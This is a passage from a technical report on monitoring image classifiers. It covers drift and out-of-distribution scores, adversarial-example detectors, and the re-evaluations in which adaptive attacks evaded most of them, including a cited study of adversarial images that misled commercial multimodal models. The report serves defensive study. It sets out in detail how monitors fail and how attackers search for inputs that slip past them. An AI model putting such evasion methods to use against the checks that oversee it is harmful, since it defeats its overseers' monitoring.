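A drift alarm does not tell an operator how much accuracy the model has lost. If the model's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten, the operator can estimate accuracy without any labels as the average confidence:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \, p_k(x_i),$$

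where $p_k(x_i)$ is the model's confidence in class $k$ for input $x_i$. NannyML, another open-source library, offers estimates of this kind.

Estimating accuracy from confidence scores fails when a shift breaks the calibration. Cheng and colleagues tested a digit classifier on clothing, where its true accuracy is zero. Its roughly 4,000 overconfident answers alone would raise the estimate to at least 38 per cent. The estimate also fails under real drift, which can leave the confidence scores unchanged.

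For label shift there is a different calculation. Suppose a camera's classifier recognises 90 per cent of animals and mistakes 5 per cent of other objects for animals. If it now labels 30.5 per cent of objects as animals, the true share $a$ must satisfy

$$0.9a + 0.05(1-a) = 0.305,$$

which gives $a = 0.3$ and an expected accuracy of 93.5 per cent. This depends on the animals looking as they did before. If fog has cut the recognition rate for animals to 60 per cent, the same 30.5 per cent means that 46 per cent of the objects are animals, and the accuracy is really 79 per cent. The classifier's outputs alone cannot reveal which of the two has happened.

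Rabanser and colleagues were able to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images in a sample. They trained a second network, a domain classifier, to distinguish current images from training images. They then checked the model's answers only on the images that the classifier most confidently identified as current.

### Scoring a single input

A detector can check a single input by measuring how confident the model is, or how far the input's activations lie from those of the training data. It can't compare distributions, because one input doesn't form a distribution.

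The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k \sigma(z)_k$, which is the confidence of the top class, computed from the raw scores $z_k$. A low value triggers the alarm. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so an input with raw scores of 12, 11 and 10 and one with 2, 1 and 0 both get a top confidence of 0.67, although the network responded much more strongly to the first.

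The energy score keeps that information. In the form that Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, use, it is

$$E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is a constant, often 1. The two inputs then score 12.4 and 2.4, and the lower value marks the less familiar one. A detector can also use the temperature within softmax. Dividing the raw scores by three made the confidence of the digit classifier in Cheng and colleagues less extreme, and a threshold of 0.6 then filtered out a large part of the clothing.

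The other scores use activations. For one unit, a detector could measure how many standard deviations the activation lies from its training average. But two units may each have a normal value while the combination is strange. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)},$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector of activations, $\mu_c$ is the average vector for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. Take two units that have a correlation of 0.9 and are both measured in standard deviations from the class average. An input at (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5, whereas one at (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7, because two units that normally rise and fall together have moved apart.

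This formula assumes that the activations of every class form a cloud with the same elliptical shape, which may not be true of real activations. The nearest-neighbour distance assumes no shape. The detector stores the activations of the training inputs and typically measures the distance from the new input to the $k$-th closest of them. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, note as a drawback that the stored set grows with the training data and requires maintaining a search index.

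A box monitor stores only two numbers per unit, the lowest and highest activation on the training data $\mathcal{D}$, with a small margin $\delta$:

$$m_i = \min_{x \in \mathcal{D}} h_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} h_i(x) + \delta.$$

A range monitor records the lowest and highest activation of each unit over the training inputs, and raises an alarm if any activation later falls outside its unit's range. It never flags a training input, but it can flag many new inputs that are harmless. With no margin added to the ranges and 10,000 training inputs, a new input from the same distribution has a probability of about 0.0002 of falling outside a given unit's range. Over 500 independent units, this gives a false-positive rate of 9.5 per cent. Some monitors therefore raise an alarm only when more than a few activations are out of range.

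Boxes can also include regions that contain no training data. A box from −3 to 3 for both units above would accept the strange input at (1.5, −1.5). To reduce this problem, developers divide the training data into clusters and fit a box to each. Yahiaoui and colleagues also count how many of an input's values fall outside each of the predicted class's boxes. They use the lowest count as the score, and a threshold on that score can control the false-positive rate.

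### Near and distant inputs

Researchers test these detectors by mixing test images from the classifier's own dataset with images from another. They call the second dataset "far" if it differs from the first in both content and style, and "near" if it resembles the first. For example, a dataset of handwritten digits is far from one of animal and vehicle photographs. The boundary is partly a convention, since Fang and colleagues list digits and clothing as near.

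*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. The last column of the table below is this report's calculation, not the paper's, and uses the normal-curve formula for AUROC and detection rate from the previous section.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Approximate detection rate at 1% false positives |
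|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 18% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100% | 100% |

NINCO contains photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, and the two CIFAR datasets contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The approximation seems reasonable, because it also closely predicts the paper's other measure, which is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set to judge 95 per cent of the other group correctly. The formula gives 59 per cent for NINCO and 17 per cent for Textures, compared with 60.9 and 18.2 per cent in the paper.

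Detectors without CLIP's broad training tend to do worse on near inputs than on far ones. On CIFAR-10, *BootOOD* (2025) lists an AUROC of 60.5 per cent on near inputs and 74.1 per cent on far inputs for a detector that combines several Mahalanobis distances. However, RankFeat, another detector in the same comparison, did better on near inputs, scoring 77.3 per cent on them and 72.2 per cent on far ones.

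More elaborate scores don't reliably beat simple ones. For inputs far from the ImageNet training data, Yahiaoui and colleagues report an AUROC of 85.2 per cent for the maximum softmax probability, 89.5 per cent for the energy score and 74.3 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's plain confidence, even though it uses more of the network's information.

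### When detection cannot be learned

Detectors normally learn from familiar data alone, and Fang and colleagues studied whether any algorithm could succeed with only that data. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grows, an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any detector in the available family can achieve. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given set, and for any share of unfamiliar inputs.

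When some familiar and unfamiliar inputs are indistinguishable, it is impossible to tell from the training data alone which detector will make fewer errors. Suppose a fifth of the familiar inputs and a fifth of the unfamiliar ones fall into this overlap. If 10 per cent of all inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything in the overlap as familiar errs on 2 per cent of inputs, and one that rejects everything in it errs on 18 per cent. If 90 per cent are unfamiliar, the two error rates swap. The better choice depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, which can't be estimated from training data that contains none.

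Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable. With $R^{in}$ for a detector's error rate on familiar inputs, $R^{out}$ for its error rate on unfamiliar ones, and $\alpha$ for the unfamiliar share,

$$\inf_h \big[(1-\alpha)R^{in}(h) + \alpha R^{out}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{out}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$. The infimum, $\inf_h$, is the lowest value that any detector $h$ in the family can reach. The left side requires one detector to do both jobs, and the right side allows a separate detector for each. In the example, the right side is zero, because accepting everything causes no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything causes none on unfamiliar ones. The left side is 0.02 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Since a set of all possible distributions includes overlapping ones, no algorithm can learn detection for all of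 them, unless the family is trivial.

Detection can also be unlearnable without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of detectors that meet three conditions: their complexity, measured by the VC dimension, is finite; at least one detector in the family would flag any given input; and there is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept. For fully connected networks and for detectors based on softmax or energy, they show that learning in this setting requires a finite number of possible inputs. Digital images satisfy that condition, but there are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, far more than any realistic training set could cover.

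Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of training data may depend on the particular distributions. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But they also show that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones. A detector that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example, essentially a nearest-neighbour detector, then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. The result is consistent with the good benchmark scores on distant images, but near images may not be separated from familiar ones by such a gap.

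### Harmless novelties, familiar errors and rare attacks

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would make mistakes if it were used to catch wrong answers. In the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, it would reject the objects photographed from the other side, although the classifier coped with them. An operator might still want an alarm because nobody had tested the classifier on such pictures, but the alarm would not prevent any errors.

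The opposite mistake, failing to flag an input that the network misreads, is more dangerous. Hodge and colleagues compare three road signs that a European car might misread. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions for which engineers designed the car. A rare European sign lies within them, but the training set contained too few pictures of it. A third sign appeared in the training data, but the network failed to learn it because of how the developers tuned the training. They count all three as out-of-distribution in some sense, but a picture of the third sign may closely resemble training pictures, so a detector that measures distance from the training data is unlikely to flag it. A detector that uses the maximum softmax probability might flag it if two classes have nearly equal scores, but neither detector will help if the network is confidently wrong.

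Rare attacks barely change the statistics that drift monitors track. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, even if every attack lands in the same histogram bin, that bin's share rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. With ten equal bins, this adds about 0.00000009 to the PSI. Sampling noise in a batch of a million adds about 0.000009, a hundred times as much, and the alarm threshold is 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also too insensitive. It requires a gap of about 0.0019 between two samples of a million, and 100 attacks can create a gap of at most 0.0001.

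Smaller batches help only if the attacks arrive together. If all 100 arrived within 1,000 inputs, they would make up a tenth of that batch, and the best method in *Failing Loudly* detected 54 per cent of shifts in that situation. If they were spread evenly over the day, about nine batches in ten would contain no attack. The same method detected 90 per cent of the shifts caused by adversarial images when it had 10,000 images, but the attack had altered at least a tenth of them and was not designed to evade the monitor. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks. The method reduces each image to a few numbers, and many different images produce the same numbers, so an attacker could in principle change the images without changing what the test measures.

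Detectors that score each input separately avoid the problem of averaging over a million inputs, but the inputs they are looking for are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If the 100 inputs were unfamiliar objects like those in NINCO, the CLIP-based detector would catch about 18 of them at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, along with roughly 10,000 false alarms. Adversarial inputs can be even harder to detect. An attacker with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ changes an ordinary picture by at most $\epsilon$, so in pixel space there is no wide gap of the kind that makes detection learnable. The change may still move the model's activations a long way, and detectors designed for attacks try to pick this up, but an adaptive attacker can search for a change that keeps the activations in the normal range too.

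An alarm from any of these monitors also doesn't identify the cause. Fog, a new camera and a large number of crude attacks can all raise the PSI by the same amount, so somebody has to inspect the inputs, perhaps starting with those that a domain classifier ranks as most unusual. The absence of an alarm only loosely limits what an attacker might be doing. With two samples of a million inputs each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 1,900 attacks with values at one end of the measured scale to trigger an alarm. Attacks whose measured values are distributed like those of clean inputs won't trigger one, however many there are.

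## Detecting adversarial inputs

An attack with a small perturbation budget hardly changes how an image looks, so detecting adversarial inputs means looking for side effects. Researchers found these by running existing attacks and noting how the altered images differed from clean ones. Each family of detectors measures one such difference and depends on the assumption that adversarial inputs in general share it, including those nobody has made yet.

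### Predictions that change too easily

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed a detector called feature squeezing in 2018. It compares the classifier's outputs on the original image and on a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colour levels or with each pixel smoothed towards its neighbours. The simplification should leave a real road sign recognisable but may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Suppose the copy keeps 8 of the 256 brightness levels, about 36 steps apart. If an attack has raised every pixel by 8 steps, roughly 78 per cent of the pixels still round to the same level and the others jump a whole level, which leaves little of the pattern the attacker chose.

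The detector then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of confidence scores, $p(x)$ for the original and $p(\tilde{x})$ for the copy:

$$s(x) = \sum_k \lvert p_k(x) - p_k(\tilde{x}) \rvert .$$

Here is the calculation for two pictures of a 30 sign, one clean and one attacked:

| Picture | 30 | 80 | Stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
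| Clean, simplified | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10 |
| Attacked, original | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| Attacked, simplified | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 + 0.65 + 0 = 1.30 |

The distance ranges from 0 to 2. If 5 per cent of clean images score above 0.4, a threshold of 0.4 flags the attacked sign at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. A detector that simplifies the image in several ways uses the largest of the resulting distances, so it needs a higher threshold to keep the same false-positive rate.

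A related test by Feinman and colleagues disturbs the network instead of the image. It switches off random units, a technique called dropout, and runs the same image through $L$ such networks. The score is the variance of the confidence vectors $p^{(r)}$:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \lVert p^{(r)} \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} p^{(r)} \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Two runs that both give (0.9, 0.1) have a score of zero. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the score is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. That is far above 0.02, the threshold that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used for handwritten digits when re-testing this method.

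### An odd position among the activations

An attack can push an image over to the "80" side of the classifier without giving it the activations of a typical 80 sign. Feinman and colleagues therefore also measured how densely training images of the predicted class $c$ surround the new image in the last hidden layer:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{s \in X_c} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

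A training image at a distance of $\sigma$ contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at $3\sigma$ only 0.0001, so in practice the density depends mostly on the nearest images. A low density triggers the alarm.

Ma and colleagues (2018) looked at how the neighbours are arranged. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so in a high-dimensional neighbourhood most of the points crowd together near the outer edge. Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates $d$ from the distances $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest training images:

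$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of 1.7, and distances of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give 26. The detector is based on the assumption that clean images lie near a low-dimensional surface and that a perturbation pushes them off it, in directions in which the training data hardly vary, which raises the value. The detector computes the value at several layers and passes the results to a small classifier, which developers have to train on examples of attacks.

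### Poor reconstruction

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses the reconstruction test for unfamiliar images to look for attacked ones. It trains autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on clean images only. It then scores each input by its reconstruction error, $\lVert x - AE(x) \rVert$.

Small perturbations are hard to detect from reconstruction error. A change of 8/255 in every pixel adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error if the autoencoder removes the change completely. If clean images typically have errors between 0.001 and 0.004, that increase is hard to distinguish from normal variation. MagNet therefore also compares the classifier's confidence scores on the image and on its reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does. If an image passes, MagNet gives the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original to try to remove any remaining perturbation.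 This step changes the classifier's input, so MagNet does more than monitor.

### Close to the decision boundary

Some attacks look for the smallest change that alters the answer, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, the border between two classes. For a linear classifier, the distance to that border is

$$d = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\lVert w_y - w_i \rVert},$$

where $z_y$ and $z_i$ are the raw scores of the predicted class and another class, and $w_y$ and $w_i$ their weights. A deep network has curved boundaries, and a detector can test the distance indirectly by adding random noise. Roth and colleagues did this in 2019 in *The Odds are Odd*, one of the defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later attacked. Their score is the lead that the predicted class loses, on average, when noise $\eta$ is added:

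$$s_i(x) = \big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_y(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

On a clean sign, "30" might lead "80" by 6 without noise and by 5.5 with it, so the score, which is the drop in the lead, is 0.5. On an attacked sign, "80" might lead "30" by 1 without noise and trail it by 3 with noise, for a score of 4.

### Layers that disagree

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) first examined how a perturbation grows as it passes through a network, comparing clean images with altered versions, layer by layer, in 12 combinations of dataset and network. Harmless alterations (crops, flips and random noise) caused an unusual jump from one layer to the next only 3.6 per cent of the time. Four standard attacks did so 87.5 per cent of the time, and the largest jump accounted for 70 per cent of the total growth on average.

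In use there is no clean version to compare with. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks, on clean images only, to reconstruct the activations of $m$ earlier layers from those of the last one. If $e_k$ is the error for layer $k$, $\sigma$ the softmax function and $H$ the entropy, which is highest when all errors are equal, the score is

$$RT(x) = \big(\log m - H(\sigma(e))\big)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_k e_k\Big).$$

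With three layers and errors of 1, 1 and 1, the first factor is zero. With errors of 1, 1 and 5, it is 0.92 and the whole score is 0.78.

A second test covers the final layer, which has no later layer to reconstruct it from. It transforms the image slightly and divides the change in the output by the change in the activations. The detector uses clean images to convert both scores to a standard normal scale, then adds their squares, so unusually low scores also count as suspicious. If the two scores were independent, the threshold for 5 per cent false positives would be about 6. An image two standard deviations from the mean on both tests would total 8 and trigger an alarm, while an image two standard deviations out on one test and one on the other would total 5 and pass.

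### Ten detectors tested again

Researchers usually test a detector first against attackers who don't know about it. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using a stronger attack than most of the designers had used. Six did much worse than their designers had claimed, even though the attacker still didn't know about the detectors. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks against each detector, with full knowledge of it, and evaded all ten.

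Distortion in the table is the average Euclidean length of the change the attacker needed. A larger increase means the detector made the attack harder.

| Detector | Dataset | Strong but oblivious attack | Distortion, fully informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Digits | 98.5% detected | 2.26, up from 2.05 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 98% detected | 2.31, up from 2.05 |
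| Detector network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false positives | 0.227, up from 0.169 |
| Kernel density | Digits | Effective | 3.81, up from 2.05 |
| Dropout | Digits | 75% detected | 3.68, up from 2.05 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | 1.1, about five times higher |
| Blurring | Digits | 80% no longer fool the classifier | No increase |

The detector network on inner layers had caught 99 per cent of simpler attacks. On CIFAR-10, the kernel density test failed even against the oblivious attacker, because it assumes that adversarial images lie in less dense regions than the originals, and 80 per cent of them lay in denser ones.

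Another detector used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the training set. Adversarial digits put more weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this result but traced it to an artifact of the dataset. The pixels at the edge of the digit images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks made them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such blank border.

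Pooling images did not help either, since the maximum mean discrepancy test could not distinguish a set of 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The best method in *Failing Loudly* did much better with samples of that size, but it used a different test and was evaluated against the much cruder fast gradient sign attack.

Carlini and Wagner found detector networks the least effective of the detection methods they tested, with little difference between networks that took the image as input and those that took the classifier's activations. Yet *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector network called ADNet as resilient to attacks on itself because it works independently of the classifier. The separate network in the table was also independent, and the informed attacker evaded it every time with about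 13 per cent more distortion. An attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two, and the next section examines a theorem that links the two tasks more closely.

### Thirteen later defences

By 2020, designers had responded to the criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. When they attacked thirteen defences that had passed peer review at the main machine-learning conferences, all thirteen lost much of their claimed protection. Only some of these were detectors, so the result covers more kinds of defence than the one from 2017.

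*The Odds are Odd* claimed to detect 71.4 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. An initial adaptive attack reduced this to 17 per cent. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise instead of one caught only 10 per cent, because it needed more lenient thresholds to maintain its false-positive rate. A refined attack reduced the detection rate to zero, so the detector flagged clean images more often than attacks.

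The accuracy that designers report for their own defence can be far too high, as it was for one defence that had no detector. Xiao and colleagues built a network with deliberately erratic gradients, and claimed 50 per cent accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked that version and reduced its accuracy to 0.16 per cent, so the network's design had ruined the protection that adversarial training gives by itself.

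A classifier by Li and colleagues used randomness and also rejected inputs with unusual confidence scores. Because of the randomness, it gave varying answers to the same unaltered image and misclassified it 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could submit one image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

Neither re-evaluation covers feature squeezing, MagNet or local intrinsic dimensionality. Carlini and various co-authors evaded those three in separate papers in 2017 and 2018.

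### Why known attacks say little about the worst case

Let $A$ be an attack program that turns an image $x$ into an adversarial one. A normal experiment measures

$$\Pr\big(s(A(x)) > \theta\big),$$

the share of that program's results that score above the threshold. A defender facing an adaptive attacker needs a different quantity, the share of images for which *every* successful change within the budget scores above it:

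$$\Pr\big(s(x+\delta) > \theta \ \text{ for all } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon \text{ with } f(x+\delta) \ne y\big).$$

A detector can catch nearly all the adversarial inputs in a test and still catch none from an attacker who searches for inputs it misses. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker can change each number by up to 8/255, each can take up to 17 values, which gives about $10^{3780}$ possible images around a single picture. Running five attack programs that each produce one altered image tests only five of these. Only a small fraction of the rest may fool the classifier, but the attacker needs just one that also passes the detector.

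The images that attack programs produce are also not a fair sample of adversarial images, because each program gives its images particular traits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that attacks which seek the smallest change produce images abnormally close to the decision boundary, while attacks which maximise the classifier's error produce images that it classifies with abnormally high confidence. The score in *The Odds are Odd* rises in both cases, so it caught both kinds of attack. But an adversarial image need not have either trait, and the adaptive attack produced images with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise.

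Detectors that learn from examples of attacks can fail even without an adaptive attacker. In a comparison by Yun and colleagues, the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had an AUROC of 98.1 per cent on ImageNet against projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeats small gradient steps. When they left PGD out of the training examples, the AUROC fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance.

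In response to these results, Carlini and Wagner ask that, for an evaluation to be convincing, designers show that a fully informed attacker fails, test on more than handwritten digits, publish their code, and report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. One of the ten detectors needed a false-positive rate of 40 per cent to catch 70 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10, which an accuracy figure alone would hide.

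Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence. They conclude that every defence needs its own attack, which can't be generated automatically and should be as simple as possible so that its failures are easy to diagnose. They also warn against relying on attacks developed on a substitute model. Even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50 per cent robustness.

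A failed attack is therefore weak evidence. It gives an upper limit on the worst-case detection rate, and the next attack may lower it.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Three recent detectors come with results against attackers who know about them. All three use a budget of 8/255 per colour value.

Yun and colleagues report the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that survive an attack, either because the classifier stays right or because the detector raises an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 33.7 per cent survived an established method for evading detectors, and 20.7 to 23.4 per cent survived attacks that directly suppressed the detector's combined score. Tailoring the attack to the detector therefore reduced its measured protection by about a third, and Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks remain to be tried. Against attackers unaware of the detector,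 its AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96 to nearly 100 per cent.

The detector did far better when combined with an adversarially trained classifier, with 93 to 94 per cent of images surviving. It is unclear how much the detector contributes. Raising its false-positive rate from 5 to 50 per cent lifts survival only to 96 or 97 per cent. Either the classifier resists most of the attacks by itself, or the attacks that fool it get very high detector scores, and the combined survival figure doesn't show which. That figure also excludes images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, which adversarial training usually makes more common.

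*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) aims to keep a detector working after the classifier it monitors is replaced. A detector trained on one network's activations is useless on another. When one was moved without adaptation, its AUROC was 29.9 per cent, meaning that it tended to score attacked images as more normal than clean ones. The method summarises four layers of the network as points in a graph, learns how the points relate in clean and attacked images, and adjusts the new network's activations so that the old detector can use them. This requires running the old network alongside the new one.

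GraphRectify averaged an AUROC of 87.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another set of photographs) and SVHN (house numbers) under four attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector. A detector trained from scratch on the new network averaged 84.0 per cent. But with only 1 per cent of the new network's training data, training from scratch worked better, with 78.9 per cent against GraphRectify's 76.4 per cent.

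GraphRectify's evaluation gives no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If the scores followed normal curves, its AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 50 per cent at 5 per cent false positives and 25 per cent at 1 per cent. The AUROC was also higher under a 100-step attack (91.2 per cent) than under a single-step one (83.6 per cent), which is a reason for caution because more steps should make an attack harder to detect. The 100-step attack fooled the classifier very successfully, but it may have been optimised mostly for that and too little for evading the detector.

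*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides the most informative of the three evaluations. Its detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier learns to recover the correct label from images that an attack has altered to fool both networks. In use, the detector's score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. The method is called "signature-guided" because the training attacks imitate each class's typical activation patterns, or signatures, to make the altered images more convincing.

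Detection rates count only successful attacks, and the four attacks in the paper include three that the verifier had not encountered in training. The table shows two of the four, an attack like the one in training and an unfamiliar one that limits the Euclidean length of the change to 3.0:

| Dataset | Training-type attack, 1% false positives | Training-type attack, 5% false positives | Euclidean attack, 5% false positives |
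|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 24.8% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The other two unfamiliar attacks, which used the per-pixel budget, gave nearly the same results as the training-type attack, but the Euclidean attack defeated the verifier on two of the three datasets. Image size may explain part of the difference between datasets. A change of 8/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the Euclidean budget of 3.0 is much larger than the per-pixel one. On an STL-10 image at its original 96 by 96 pixels, the same change has a length of 5.2, so the Euclidean budget was the smaller one if the experiment kept that size.

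Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested four simpler detectors, attacking each one's own score. These included the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and a Mahalanobis distance, which work reasonably well on some unfamiliar images. Between 97 and 100 per cent of attacks got past the four detectors. The verifier did better because it was trained against an adaptive attacker. Without that training, 99.8 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 got past it. Adding the signatures slightly reduced detection, from an AUROC of 83.2 per cent to 79.1 per cent, but made the verifier more accurate on clean images.

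Most of the independently confirmed results are negative. Hosseini and colleagues independently found an attack on *The Odds are Odd* very similar to Tramèr and colleagues'. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences accepted that the attacks on their work were effective, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Carlini and Wagner reproduced several of the original detectors' successes, but against simple attacks. The figures for the three recent detectors come from their own designers, and GraphRectify's evaluation cites the layer-inconsistency detector without testing it. The code for that detector and for the verifier is public, so others can attack both.

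### What an imperfect detector is worth

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have full knowledge, and that a detector may still stop the rest. There is good evidence that detectors can stop oblivious attackers, who do not know a detector is in use. Dropout caught 95 per cent of their strong attacks on CIFAR-10. Yun and colleagues also tested an attack that sends the classifier 1,000 queries and uses only its answers. Without a defence, 5.5 per cent of images survived the attack, compared with 97.6 per cent with their detector, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

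Simple attacks are also a realistic concern. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used a roughly decade-old technique to alter images so that commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 misperceived them. Their attacks on identity recognition and content filters succeeded 22 to 100 per cent of the time across six models, without access to the models' weights. They call the robustness of such systems a largely unsolved problem. They also note that an attacker could test images privately before using them, and would then learn which images get caught even without knowing why.

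Attackers can often evade a detector even when its parameters are secret. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knew only the type of detector and trained a similar one on separate data. Against the detector that adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, this attacker succeeded 98 per cent of the time, with 4 per cent more distortion than without the defence. Against the dropout detector on handwritten digits, the attacker succeeded 90 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent with somewhat more distortion.

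Another argument for detectors is that they force attackers to distort inputs more. On handwritten digits, detectors based on dropout and kernel density nearly doubled the distortion needed, enough that people might begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, dropout increased it fivefold, but the changes were still invisible, so an attacker who only needed to escape human notice was no worse off. Some attacks, such as putting a sticker on a road sign, don't need to be invisible.

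The verifier also makes attacks harder, because at its working thresholds only 57 per cent of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 get past it. If an attacker can try again with another image and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 82 per cent after two attempts and 92 per cent after three. An attacker with a copy of the verifier can test images privately and send only one that works. Without a copy, the attacker risks setting off alarms that the defender can act on, particularly if another monitor compares successive queries.

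The defender also faces a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. On the service with 100 attacks among a million daily inputs, the verifier would catch 39 attacks a day at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, but raise about 50,000 false alarms. At a 1 per cent rate, it would catch about 22 attacks.

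## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting an attack is only slightly easier than classifying correctly despite it. When an attacker has altered a picture of a 30 sign, a robust classifier must still answer "30", whereas a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Yet anyone with a detector that withstands all attacks up to some distance can build a classifier that withstands all attacks up to half that distance, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. Tramèr still concludes that strong claims about detectors deserve as much suspicion as strong claims about classifiers, but that conclusion depends on further assumptions about computing power and attackers.

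### Robust risk with and without rejection

Robust risk is the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error, so it equals one minus the robust accuracy. For a classifier $f$ and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, it is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{adv}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \ne y\}\Big].$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is an altered version of the image $x$, $d$ is the metric, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. An input counts as an error if any change within the budget succeeds.

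For detection, Tramèr treats the classifier and its alarm as one system $g$, which outputs either a class or a rejection, written $\bot$. Its robust risk is

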